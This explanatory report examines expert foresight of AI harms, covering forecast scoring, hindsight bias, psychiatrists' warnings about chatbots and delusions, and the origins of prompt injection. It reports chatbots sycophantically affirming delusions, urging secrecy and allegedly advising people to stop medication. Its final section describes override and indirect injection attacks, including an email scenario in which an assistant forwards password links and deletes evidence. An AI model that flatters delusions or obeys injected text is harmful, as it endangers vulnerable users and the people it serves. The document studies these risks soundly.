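# How well domain experts anticipate harms from AI before incidents accumulate

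## What it means to anticipate a harm, and how to judge a warning

A domain expert on harms from artificial intelligence (AI) is someone who knows the field where a harm would occur, such as psychiatry, computer security, teaching or medicine. Many know little about how AI systems work. Since ChatGPT brought chatbots into wide use in late 2022, domain experts have published warnings about particular harms, often before anyone had recorded more than a handful of cases. Some of the warnings matched what followed and some did not, and some harms occurred without any warning from the experts best placed to foresee them.

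Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot, and several psychiatrists warn that it will make some of their patients worse. Nobody has recorded a case yet. The company can change the product now, based on their judgment, or release it and wait for cases. A regulator faces the same choice for a whole industry. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people open to serious harm. In 2025, several AI companies acted without waiting for a case. They added safeguards before releasing new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

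The problem is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. He argued that people know too little about a young technology's effects to justify controlling it, and that by the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. The problems are now well known, but changing the car means changing many other things that have grown up around it.

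Collingridge concluded that prediction was hopeless, and that people should prefer technologies whose mistakes they can find and undo quickly. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires at least a rough prediction of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. He also points out that ignorance comes in degrees, since a person thinking about the electric car in 1990 could foresee far more than a person thinking about the car in 1908. Croy seems to be right about this, and expert warnings are worth checking only if he is.

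Experts may be able to foresee harms from a new technology because, as Edward Parson observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. For example, a new industrial process may release a pollutant that toxicologists have studied for decades. Parson writes, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge made a related point, that knowledge about a class of similar decisions can help people avoid "big mistakes" even when they lack working knowledge of the technology itself.

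A pharmacist can use what she already knows to anticipate harms from a chatbot that gives advice on medicines, without understanding neural networks. She knows who is vulnerable, such as patients with weak livers, who tolerate overdoses badly. She also knows a mechanism of harm, which is that many cold remedies contain the same painkiller, so people double their dose without noticing. And she may remember earlier cases, such as what her customers did with advice from health websites.

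But it does not make her a reliable judge of the chatbot. Parson also lists the kinds of risk that societies have handled badly, including risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation and risks from diffuse, loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions. An expert can know exactly how patients come to harm and still misjudge what the chatbot will tell them or how many will ask it.

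### Hazard, exposure, harm and incident

Much confusion about warnings comes from mixing up a danger with the damage it does. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries), separates the two. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm, including damage to mental health. An AI incident is one in which the system does lead to harm, directly or indirectly. A near miss remains a hazard. The paper illustrates risk with a chemical plant, where an explosion matters more if many people live nearby because exposure is greater. Exposure covers how many people meet the hazard, how often and for how long.

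A sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees with whatever its user believes, is a hazard. The exposure is the people prone to delusions who talk to it, perhaps for hours every night. If one of them stops taking medication because the chatbot endorsed a false belief, that is a harm. Some harms are never documented, but a warning can be checked only against events on record, so the harm counts as an incident once someone has documented it and the chatbot's part in it.

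Exposure also explains how a danger can go unnoticed for a year and then appear widely. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one in 100,000 of its users each year. A trial with 10,000 users would most likely find no cases, since the expected number is 0.1 a year. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, and the same rate among 700 million users gives 7,000 cases a year. But many of those people would have fallen ill without a chatbot. Nobody can say how many of the cases the chatbot caused without knowing the base rate, which is how often people fall ill anyway.

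A warning is a dated public statement that a named harm may follow from AI. A forecast states the expectation as a probability or a quantity, such as a 30% chance that a certain harm will reach a certain size by a certain date. Warnings without numbers take more judgment to assess than forecasts, which anyone can score with simple arithmetic.

### Five tests for a warning

Suppose a pharmacist writes of the medicines chatbot, "AI advice on medicines could put patients at serious risk." If the chatbot poisons ten thousand people, she was right. If it gives one person a bad week, she can still claim she was right. If nothing happens, she can reply that she only said "could" and that the harm may still come. Since no possible record of incidents would contradict her statement, no record can support it either.

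Her colleague writes: "Within a year of launch, poison centres will record at least fifty accidental overdoses of paracetamol in adults who followed the chatbot's dosing advice, because it checks each cold remedy separately and does not add up the paracetamol they share." A year later a checker can put five questions to the record:

- Did the outcome occur?
- Did it come about by the stated mechanism?
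- Did it fall on the people named?
- Did it come when the warning said it would?
- Was it as large?

How exact a warning has to be depends on what someone means to do with it. Suppose the poison centres record sixteen accidental overdoses of paracetamol, nearly all in small children whose parents got an adult dose from the chatbot. The pharmacist was right about the outcome and the timing but wrong about the mechanism and the people affected, and the number of overdoses is about a third of the minimum she stated. A newspaper would probably still report that she had predicted the harm. Yet if the company had followed her advice literally and taught the chatbot to add up paracetamol across cold remedies, it would have prevented hardly any of these overdoses. Withholding all advice on doses would have been a cruder response, but it would have prevented all sixteen.

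A warning that gets only the outcome right is weak evidence of foresight, because when hundreds of millions of people use a product, at least one example of almost any bad outcome will turn up. Predicting the mechanism is a harder test because there are many more ways to get it wrong. Timing also matters in practice, because people need time to act on a warning. A warning's lead time is the interval between the warning and the first well-documented cases, and a lead time of three weeks is little use to a company that needs six months to change its product.

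Judging expert foresight fairly requires counting both false alarms and misses. A warning was a false alarm if the technology is in wide use and the harm has not appeared at the stated time and scale. A miss is a documented harm that the relevant experts had not warned of.

### Scoring a forecast

For forecasts, the usual method comes from the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. For events that either happen or do not, the modern version of the Brier score is

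B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of events. In words, it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version added the gap for "rain" to the gap for "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2.)

Here are two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, on three events in the chatbot's first year.

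| Event | Happened? | Ana's forecast | Squared gap | Ben's forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison centres record ten or more overdoses | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| A court holds the company liable | No | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| The company withdraws the chatbot | No | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.047** | | **0.333** |

Ben was certain three times and right twice. His one confident error was enough to make his score worse than 0.25, which is what someone would get by answering 0.5 to everything.

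Bluffing doesn't improve a forecaster's average score either. If she believes an event has probability q but states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on what she states, and it is zero when p = q. If she believes the probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 1 gives a worse one, 0.30.

A score means little without a comparison, and the base rate is a natural one. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42. The forecaster clearly knew more than how often it rains.

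Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an expert is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she puts at 70% take place. Calibration is desirable, but it isn't enough to make a forecast useful. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Brier similarly argued that the most useful forecasts are those near 0 or 100%, provided the forecaster can justify them.

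Calibration takes many forecasts to measure, so it is hard to measure for harms that are rare or can happen only once. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff asks who could refute a person claiming that there had been a 7% chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s. The fact that no such war happened rules out only an estimate of 100%.

### Hindsight, selection and warnings that work

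Fischhoff mainly studied how people's judgment changes once they know how things turned out. He gave students in Israel short passages about unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence reporting one of the outcomes as true, so most of them received a false ending. Everyone then used the passage to judge how probable each outcome had been.

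Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. The probability given to a Gurkha victory, which never happened, rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who believed it had. This effect, called hindsight bias, appeared in all 24 such comparisons Fischhoff could make across the passages, and it raised the probability of the reported outcome by 10.8 percentage points on average. In a further experiment, he asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and the increase was still 9.2 points.

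Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 participants, finding a gap of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, and a gap of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failure's result is reported in almost the same words, so it may be the same study counted twice. The size of hindsight bias is less certain than its existence, which is supported by much more than this one design. Roese and Vohs (2012) count more than 800 papers on it, with evidence from fields as far apart as labour disputes and medical diagnosis.

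People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events on the trips were. When asked weeks or months later to recall their estimates, the same people overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had occurred. An expert who says in 2026 that in 2023 she expected the harms that followed may therefore be sincere but wrong. Only a dated text can settle whether she did, and the safest way to judge that text is to decide what would count as a successful prediction before looking at the outcome.

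Warnings with known dates are weak evidence of foresight if they were chosen because they came true. Suppose experts publish 200 warnings, each with a 5% chance of coming true by luck alone. About ten will come true, and someone who looks only at those ten will conclude that experts are remarkably good at anticipating harms. The easiest way to make this mistake is to start with a known harm, perhaps from a database of AI incidents, and search backwards for someone who predicted it. People now cite a psychiatrist's 2023 warning about chatbots and delusions because cases followed, and they have much less reason to cite warnings that came to nothing. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." The remedy is to collect warnings by a rule that ignores how they turned out, then follow every one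 forward.

Even then, a warning can look false because people listened to it. In the 1970s many observers thought nuclear power too catastrophic a risk for the normal methods of assessment. Parson sets those fears against the record. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 has a projected death toll of zero, and projected radiation deaths from Fukushima in 2011 round to zero as well. He gives much of the credit to precaution, in the form of layered safety systems, trained operators and, at Fukushima, a rapid evacuation. (The evacuation itself killed about fifty ill and elderly people, so acting on a danger has its own victims.)

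Chernobyl shows what could happen with much less of that precaution. The reactor had a dangerous design and its operators had too little training. The 1986 accident killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and projections put later cancer deaths at about 4,000. Parson compares this with some 13,200 deaths from American coal plant pollution in 2010. So those who feared nuclear power had identified a real mechanism, but most of them had probably overstated how much harm it would do.

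The biological safeguards of 2025 may leave a similar puzzle. If no novice ever builds a weapon with a chatbot's help, the safeguards may have worked, the models may never have been much help, or the real obstacle may have been materials and laboratory skill. Bengio and colleagues say that the strength of such material barriers remains hard to assess. A checker can narrow down the explanations somewhat by looking where the precaution was weaker, for instance at models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, and by asking companies about near misses and blocked attempts. If nothing turns up there either, the warning was probably a false alarm. Defenders who still say that it prevented the harm should be able to name a measure that someone took after the warning and before the harm was due, and explain how it would have blocked the mechanism the warning described.

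## Psychiatrists' warnings about chatbots and delusions

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that could play the part of a psychotherapist. It picked out key words in what a person typed and turned them into open-ended questions, without understanding any of it. People still confided in it. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he wrote that even brief contact with such a program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He also opposed using chatbots to treat mental disorders, as Diel, Torous and colleagues note in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026).

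This was an early warning about chatbots, but not really about psychosis. Weizenbaum used "delusional thinking" to mean the belief that the program understood the person typing, and he did not report that ELIZA had made anyone ill. Psychiatrists use "delusion" for a false belief that someone keeps despite clear evidence against it, and "psychosis" for a state in which a person can no longer tell what is real, often because of delusions or hallucinations.

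In August 2023, about nine months after the release of ChatGPT, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published a short editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* titled *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?* He thought that they might well do so. His concern came from trying ChatGPT himself, not from patient cases. He had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, as he recalls in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

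Østergaard suspected that chatbots could feed delusions in people already prone to psychosis by creating what he called cognitive dissonance. Chatbots write so realistically that a user easily gets the impression that "there is a real person at the other end" (editorial quoted in Psychology Today's *Can AI Chatbots Worsen Psychosis and Cause Delusions?*, 2025), yet the user also knows that nobody is there. He added that the inner workings of chatbots are so obscure that they leave "ample room for speculation" and paranoia.

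He then invented examples of what patients might say, covering delusions of persecution, reference (the belief that ordinary events carry a personal message), thought broadcasting, guilt and grandeur. In the persecution example, a foreign intelligence agency spies on the user through the chatbot. In the grandeur example, the user reports staying up all night with the chatbot and working out a way to cut carbon emissions that will save the planet, then adds, "I have just emailed it to Al Gore."

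### The climate plan and the stock market

Two years later a Danish man in his twenties arrived at a psychiatric emergency department with his family. Neither he nor they had any history of mental illness. He had begun using ChatGPT heavily while writing his master's thesis, then uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the next few weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from the US tariffs imposed in April 2025 by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT kept endorsing these ideas and urged him not to share them with people who did not understand him. He contacted several politicians and spent two days wandering the grounds of parliament until the security service asked him to leave. His doctors eventually diagnosed a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Seven months after leaving hospital,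 he was well and working full time.

The man's psychiatrist and Østergaard published the case together in August 2026 and pointed out how closely it resembled the invented examples. The resemblance is striking. A user develops a plan to save the world in conversation with a chatbot and sends it to politicians. Even the example of reference fits fairly well, since the imagined user has received a message that he is "not allowed to convey". (One detail is off. The imagined user had been up all night, while the real one slept about eight hours, according to his smartwatch.)

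But people with grandiose delusions believed they were saving the world and wrote to politicians long before there were chatbots. A psychiatrist inventing a grandiose delusion about any new technology would probably come up with something similar. The less obvious part of the climate example is that the user develops his theory with the chatbot, which is the feature of the later cases that worries psychiatrists most. In the intelligence agency example, the chatbot is only something to fear, as a radio or a satellite might be.

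The man had mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but nobody asked further. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article about American cases. The journalist had looked for Danish cases and found none. He contacted the journalist, who interviewed the man's psychiatrist. The full extent of the grandiose delusions became clear only when the psychiatrist read the chat log. Doctors may therefore have missed many more cases like this, and the ones on record came to light partly because of press attention.

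### What later studies found

By the summer of 2025 Østergaard had received many messages from chatbot users, their relatives and journalists. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), a follow-up editorial, described the move "from guesswork to emerging cases". The messages were not a random sample. Monthly views of the 2023 editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, according to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), and people who had seen no trouble from chatbots had no reason to write to him. Østergaard seems to have understood this, as he told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" that chatbots were a cause of delusions, but that his personal opinion was "quite uninteresting" until somebody tested it.

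He then searched the psychiatric records of his own health region, the Central Denmark Region, with Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. The records covered nearly 54,000 patients and more than ten million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025, as Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health*. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read these independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions had worsened in eleven. Six had suicidal thoughts that chatbots seemed to have worsened, or had asked about methods of self-injury. Five had used chatbots to fixate on calories, which worsened their eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients whose chatbot use looked constructive,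 for instance to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

Thirty-eight patients in 54,000 is about one in 1,400. This almost certainly undercounts the people who got worse while using a chatbot, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbot use. It could still overstate how many people chatbots made worse, since some of the 38 might have deteriorated anyway. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says that the researchers saw "only the tip of the iceberg". The number of worrying notes rose over time, which he attributes partly to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

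A search of American records produced similar cases. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* covers notes written at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The search found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way, and three raters sorted them into groups:

| Group | Patients |
|---|---|
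| "AI psychosis" | 28 |
| Neutral use of AI | 17 |
| Delusions about AI, with no documented use of a chatbot | 28 |

"AI psychosis" is a label that journalists and some psychiatrists use, not a recognised diagnosis. Of the 28 patients to whom the raters applied it, 17 (60.7%) were having their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in the other two groups. The raters judged that AI had mainly amplified an existing condition in 18 of the 28. These findings are compatible because a first episode often builds up over months, and a chatbot can worsen one that has already begun.

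Most of the Vanderbilt cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for flattery. The researchers see this as a sign that sycophancy matters. They may be right, but most cases would probably have fallen in that period whatever the model was like, because it covers 23 of the 40 months they searched and far more people were using chatbots by then.

For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Benjamin Buck and A. J. Maheux surveyed young adults, including people who had never been patients. Those at elevated risk of psychosis were more likely to turn to chatbots for emotional support and to treat them as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. They also reported delusion-like experiences with chatbots much more often. One would expect these results if chatbots harm vulnerable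 people, but also if vulnerable people have odd experiences with everything, including chatbots. Because Buck and Maheux questioned everyone only once, they make no claim about cause.

For a study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Elaine Shen and colleagues gave ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might plausibly type and 79 ordinary ones for comparison. The Washington Times (2026) reported that all the versions they tested often responded inappropriately to the psychotic statements, and that the free version was the most likely to affirm them. This is good evidence of a hazard but weaker evidence of harm, because a bad reply does damage only if a better one would have helped. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) makes this point and adds that the obvious alternative, contradicting the delusion, often doesn't work either.

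The largest numbers come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal planning. These figures come from software that flags conversations. *Speaking to No One* (Brosnahan and Lipińska, 2026) cautions that a flag is not a diagnosis and that the data do not show whether users' distress began before or after they started using the chatbot.

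### How many cases chance would produce

Half a million people a week sounds like an epidemic, but many people have psychosis anyway. In a review of studies from around the world published in 2019, Hannah Jongsma and colleagues estimated that about 26.6 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. Suppose that ChatGPT's users are typical of the people in those studies, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone's sanity. The expected number of new cases among its users each year is then

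800,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 213,000

or roughly 4,100 a week. A cruder method gives an even higher figure. About 3% of Americans go through psychosis at some point in their lives. Spread over sixty years of adult life, that is 50 per 100,000 a year, or 400,000 people among 800 million.

All of these 213,000 people would be ChatGPT users who became psychotic, but few would appear in the news, because most would have used it to write emails. If even one in a hundred were using it intensively when the illness began, more than 2,000 people a year would, by coincidence, become psychotic after weeks of long conversations with a chatbot. The true share may well be higher, since people entering a manic episode tend to talk and write a great deal, and a chatbot is always available. The published cases number in the dozens, so their number alone cannot show that chatbots cause psychosis.

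OpenAI's estimate also can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about one in 300 people has schizophrenia. If the rate were the same among ChatGPT's users, around 2.7 million of them would have it, before counting anyone with bipolar disorder. The 560,000 people flagged in a week could all have been ill already, or they could include tens of thousands whom ChatGPT had made ill.

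### Telling cause from coincidence

Coincidence explains the number of cases better than it explains their content. In the young Danish man's chat log, an ordinary conversation turned into an elaborate delusion over several weeks, as ChatGPT offered praise and linked his thoughts to events in the news. He is sure that he would not have fallen ill without it, and so are the two psychiatrists who reported the case, though they accept that nobody can know. He had also been under great strain. He had a thesis to finish, a relative was dying, both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, and a foot injury had stopped him exercising. Men in their twenties are also at an age when first manic episodes often occur.

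Chat logs from many patients would be more useful than logs from one for working out whether heavy chatbot use contributes to delusions or is a symptom of illness. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who is studying such logs with colleagues at Stanford, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The logs are timestamped, so researchers can compare them with medical histories. If the long nights of chatting usually begin after a patient's mood and sleep have changed, heavy use is probably a symptom. If they begin weeks earlier, and the strangest ideas appear first in the chatbot's messages, it is much harder to attribute the chatting to the illness.

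When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a side effect, they check whether it goes away when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when the patient starts again. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre et al., 2025), the first clinical case report of AI-associated psychosis, describes a similar sequence. A 26-year-old medical professional with no earlier psychosis or mania came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She recovered in hospital, then relapsed three months later after returning to long chatbot sessions. But she had also stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted prescription stimulants, and she had lost a lot of sleep before both episodes. Any of these could have caused the relapse.

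Experiments would avoid this problem. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot that agrees with them or one that gently questions them, then measure how firmly they hold an odd belief. Østergaard has called for such experiments, along with more case reports and interviews with patients. The experiments could settle whether a chatbot's agreement strengthens false beliefs. But no ethics committee would let researchers try to induce psychosis, so they would still have to infer the risk of illness from small shifts in conviction.

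National health records could reveal a rise in psychosis if it were large enough. Denmark has about 6 million people, so at Jongsma's rate it would see about 1,600 first episodes a year, and that number would commonly vary by 40 in either direction by chance. If half of all Danes use chatbots and chatbots doubled users' risk, there would be 800 extra cases a year, which would be easy to detect. If chatbots raised the risk by 5%, the 40 extra cases could not be distinguished from chance variation. Among 800 million users worldwide, however, a 5% increase would mean over 10,000 additional people with psychosis every year. A small country's records could therefore rule out a very large increase but not a smaller one that is still serious. To detect the smaller increase, researchers would have to pool records from many countries or follow heavy users separately.

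None of the clinical studies above makes this kind of comparison. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, but they had no record of which users later fell ill. Diel and colleagues found 119 articles on how chatbots might harm mental health, and only seven were about psychosis, most of them theoretical.

A count of new cases would also miss some of the harm. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) reviews press reports in which chatbots allegedly advised people to stop their medication, see less of their families or avoid seeking help. Someone with schizophrenia who relapses after such advice is not a new case, though the chatbot has harmed them. To find such people, researchers would need to look at relapses and lengths of hospital stay as well as first episodes.

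### Delusions about technology and delusions built with it

Some clinicians doubt that there is much new about delusions involving chatbots. People with psychosis have worked the latest technology into their delusions for more than a century, as *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* recounts. Patients have believed that radios, then televisions, then websites were sending them secret messages. These technologies supplied the content of the delusions, but there is little reason to think that television made psychosis more common. On this view, a patient in 2025 who thinks that ChatGPT has chosen him would have thought the same of the radio in 1935. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, call the phenomenon a contemporary presentation of "familiar psychopathology".

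The Vanderbilt figures partly support this view. For every patient the raters classed as having AI psychosis, another had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot. AI got into people's delusions from the news.

Still, Carlbring and Andersson accept that chatbots differ from books and films because they converse. A man who believes that a newsreader is sending him signals gets no reply when he asks her about it, and his sister will probably tell him he is wrong if he asks her. A chatbot may tell him he is right and offer further evidence. In one press case that Augustin and colleagues describe, a user uploaded a receipt from a Chinese restaurant and asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages. ChatGPT agreed that the receipt needed "a full forensic-textual glyph analysis" and claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend and intelligence agencies. Augustin and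 colleagues suggest that psychiatry may be seeing a shift from delusions about technology to delusions that people construct with it, but they call this a working hypothesis.

If chatbots merely provide new content for delusions, delusions about AI should become more common while those about satellites and television become rarer, and the total should stay about the same. If chatbots also create or sustain delusions, the total should rise, or episodes should last longer and come back more often. Even if Carlbring and Andersson are right that the illness is an old one, chatbots could still be making it worse.

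### The 2023 warning under the five tests

Østergaard's editorial was most accurate about the outcome. Clinicians in Denmark and the United States have documented people developing or elaborating delusions during long exchanges with chatbots. But some patients were bound to have delusions involving ChatGPT, whether or not it made them worse. The bolder part of the hypothesis was that chatbots would make people worse. Case reports and chat logs indicate that this probably happened to at least some patients, though nobody has measured how many.

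Østergaard did less well at predicting the mechanism. By 2025 he and most others in the field were blaming sycophancy, in which a chatbot praises a user's slightly odd idea, the user comes back with a stranger one, and the cycle repeats. This differs from his 2023 explanation, the dissonance of talking to someone who isn't there, because a chatbot can flatter users without seeming like a person. Dolan writes as if the 2023 editorial had already described a chatbot that confirms far-fetched ideas. But Augustin and colleagues mention only realism and technical complexity when they summarise it, and Østergaard himself cites his 2025 editorial for sycophancy. Fischhoff's work on hindsight suggests that many people will make the mistake of reading the later explanation into the earlier text.

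There is some direct evidence for the sycophancy part of Østergaard's explanation. Moore and colleagues, whose work Augustin and colleagues summarise, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people with delusional conversations and found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. Without a similar count for people who stayed well, it is hard to know how unusual that is. The other part of the explanation, the obscurity of the technology, looks less important in at least one case. The patient whom Pierre and colleagues describe became psychotic despite having worked with language models and understanding them well.

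Brosnahan and Lipińska still defend the dissonance theory. They argue that a chatbot seems to offer a relationship when there is nobody to have one with, and that lonely or distressed people may resolve this conflict by deciding that a real being is hidden or trapped inside. This fits the patients who fall in love with a chatbot or try to free it, but it fits the young man with the stock-market theory less well because his delusions were mostly about himself.

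The difference matters for prevention. A company that took the 2023 mechanism literally might have made its chatbot sound less human and regularly reminded users that they were talking to a machine, but it would have had little reason to stop the chatbot from agreeing with everything users said. Such reminders may also do little. Brosnahan and Lipińska, who largely share Østergaard's original diagnosis, say that explicit disclaimers often fail.

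Østergaard named people prone to psychosis as the group at risk. Most of the documented patients fit that description, including the psychiatric patients in Central Denmark, but several don't obviously fit. One is the Danish student. Another, whom Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe from press reports, is a 29-year-old mother of two who had no psychiatric history when she asked ChatGPT for advice on her marriage and came to believe in interdimensional "guardians". If "prone" means having a personal or family history of serious mental illness, which is how a doctor would pick out patients to warn, then the harm has gone beyond the group Østergaard named, and advice to that group alone would not have reached the student. Counting the student and the mother as prone because they had delusions would make the prediction impossible to disprove, since "prone" would then cover everyone who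 develops them.

Østergaard didn't say when he expected cases to appear, so the timing of his prediction can't be checked. The first wave of press reports came in May 2025, 21 months after the editorial, and Pierre and colleagues published their case report in December 2025, 28 months after it. Either interval would have been long enough to change a product. Østergaard's warning was early, but at least one relevant case was already public when he wrote it in August 2023. In July 2023 prosecutors told a London court about Jaswant Singh Chail, who had broken into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. The judge later concluded that he had been psychotic.

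He gave no number either. His later search of the records found that psychiatrists in his region had noted worsened delusions in eleven patients by the middle of 2025. That would have confirmed a prediction of at least ten, but a prediction of a hundred would have been far too high, unless the notes were too incomplete to tell.

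## Security researchers' warnings about prompt injection and AI-assisted attacks

Security researchers can test their warnings by attacking systems themselves, whereas Østergaard could not ethically test his in 2023 by trying to make someone psychotic. Such tests let security researchers establish that language models have a serious weakness years before anyone documented a criminal using it. They had much more trouble predicting when criminals would use it and how much damage they would do.

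Prompt injection is a weakness in which an AI system treats text it reads as an instruction. In a late 2023 interview with RedMonk, a technology analyst firm, the programmer Simon Willison explained it using the example of a translation app. The developer writes an instruction to translate whatever follows into French. The app adds the user's text after that instruction, and the language model receives both as one piece of text. If the user's text asks for a poem about a pirate instead, the model may well write the poem.

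The model cannot reliably distinguish the developer's words from the user's because both reach it in one long sequence. A translator would have a similar problem if the letter she had to translate contained an order and was on the same sheet, in the same handwriting, as her manager's orders.

Companies now label each piece of text with its origin, but Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models judge where a text came from more by its style than by its label, as Willison reports on his blog. Some attacks work by imitating the way a model writes out its own reasoning. When the three researchers reworded such texts to remove this style, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would see no difference in meaning.

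### A flaw that database programmers had seen before

Many early websites looked up a customer by pasting whatever the customer typed into a database command. From the late 1990s, attackers exploited this by typing text that the database would run as part of the command. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands. They can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never runs the text.

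In early May 2022, a small security company called Preamble was testing GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and found that a sentence telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions was enough to override them. The company reported the attack to OpenAI on 3 May. Its chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, recounts in Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) that the method reminded him of SQL injection. He called the attack "command injection" in a patent application. Preamble also designed a defence, similar to the fix for SQL injection, that marks some of the model's input as trusted and the rest as untrusted.

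Preamble sells protection against these attacks and published this account four years later, so its claim that AI has grown "as we anticipated" should be read with the caution that Fischhoff's work on hindsight recommends. Its report to OpenAI was also private, so other companies could not act on it. McHugh concedes that prompt injection mattered little at the time. The hazard was real, but almost no one was exposed to it, because the models of 2022 could not browse the web or open anyone's files. One of Preamble's first demonstrations only made GPT-3 label a sentence about a banana as false.

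Willison named prompt injection in a blog post in September 2022. He did not discover it and has never claimed to. By the time of the RedMonk interview, he was also describing a specific harm. He imagined an assistant called Marvin that reads its owner's email, and a stranger who emails the owner with instructions for Marvin to find any password reset links, forward them and delete the evidence. Willison knew of nobody who had lost money to such an attack, but he thought somebody inevitably would.

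In the translation app, the attacker is the user. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that he could be somebody else entirely. He could leave instructions on a web page, in an email or in shared code, and wait for another person's AI system to read them. They called this indirect prompt injection and made it work on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, using text on a web page that human visitors could not see. (They first released the paper in February 2023 but must have revised it later, since it now discusses GPT-4, which came out in March.)

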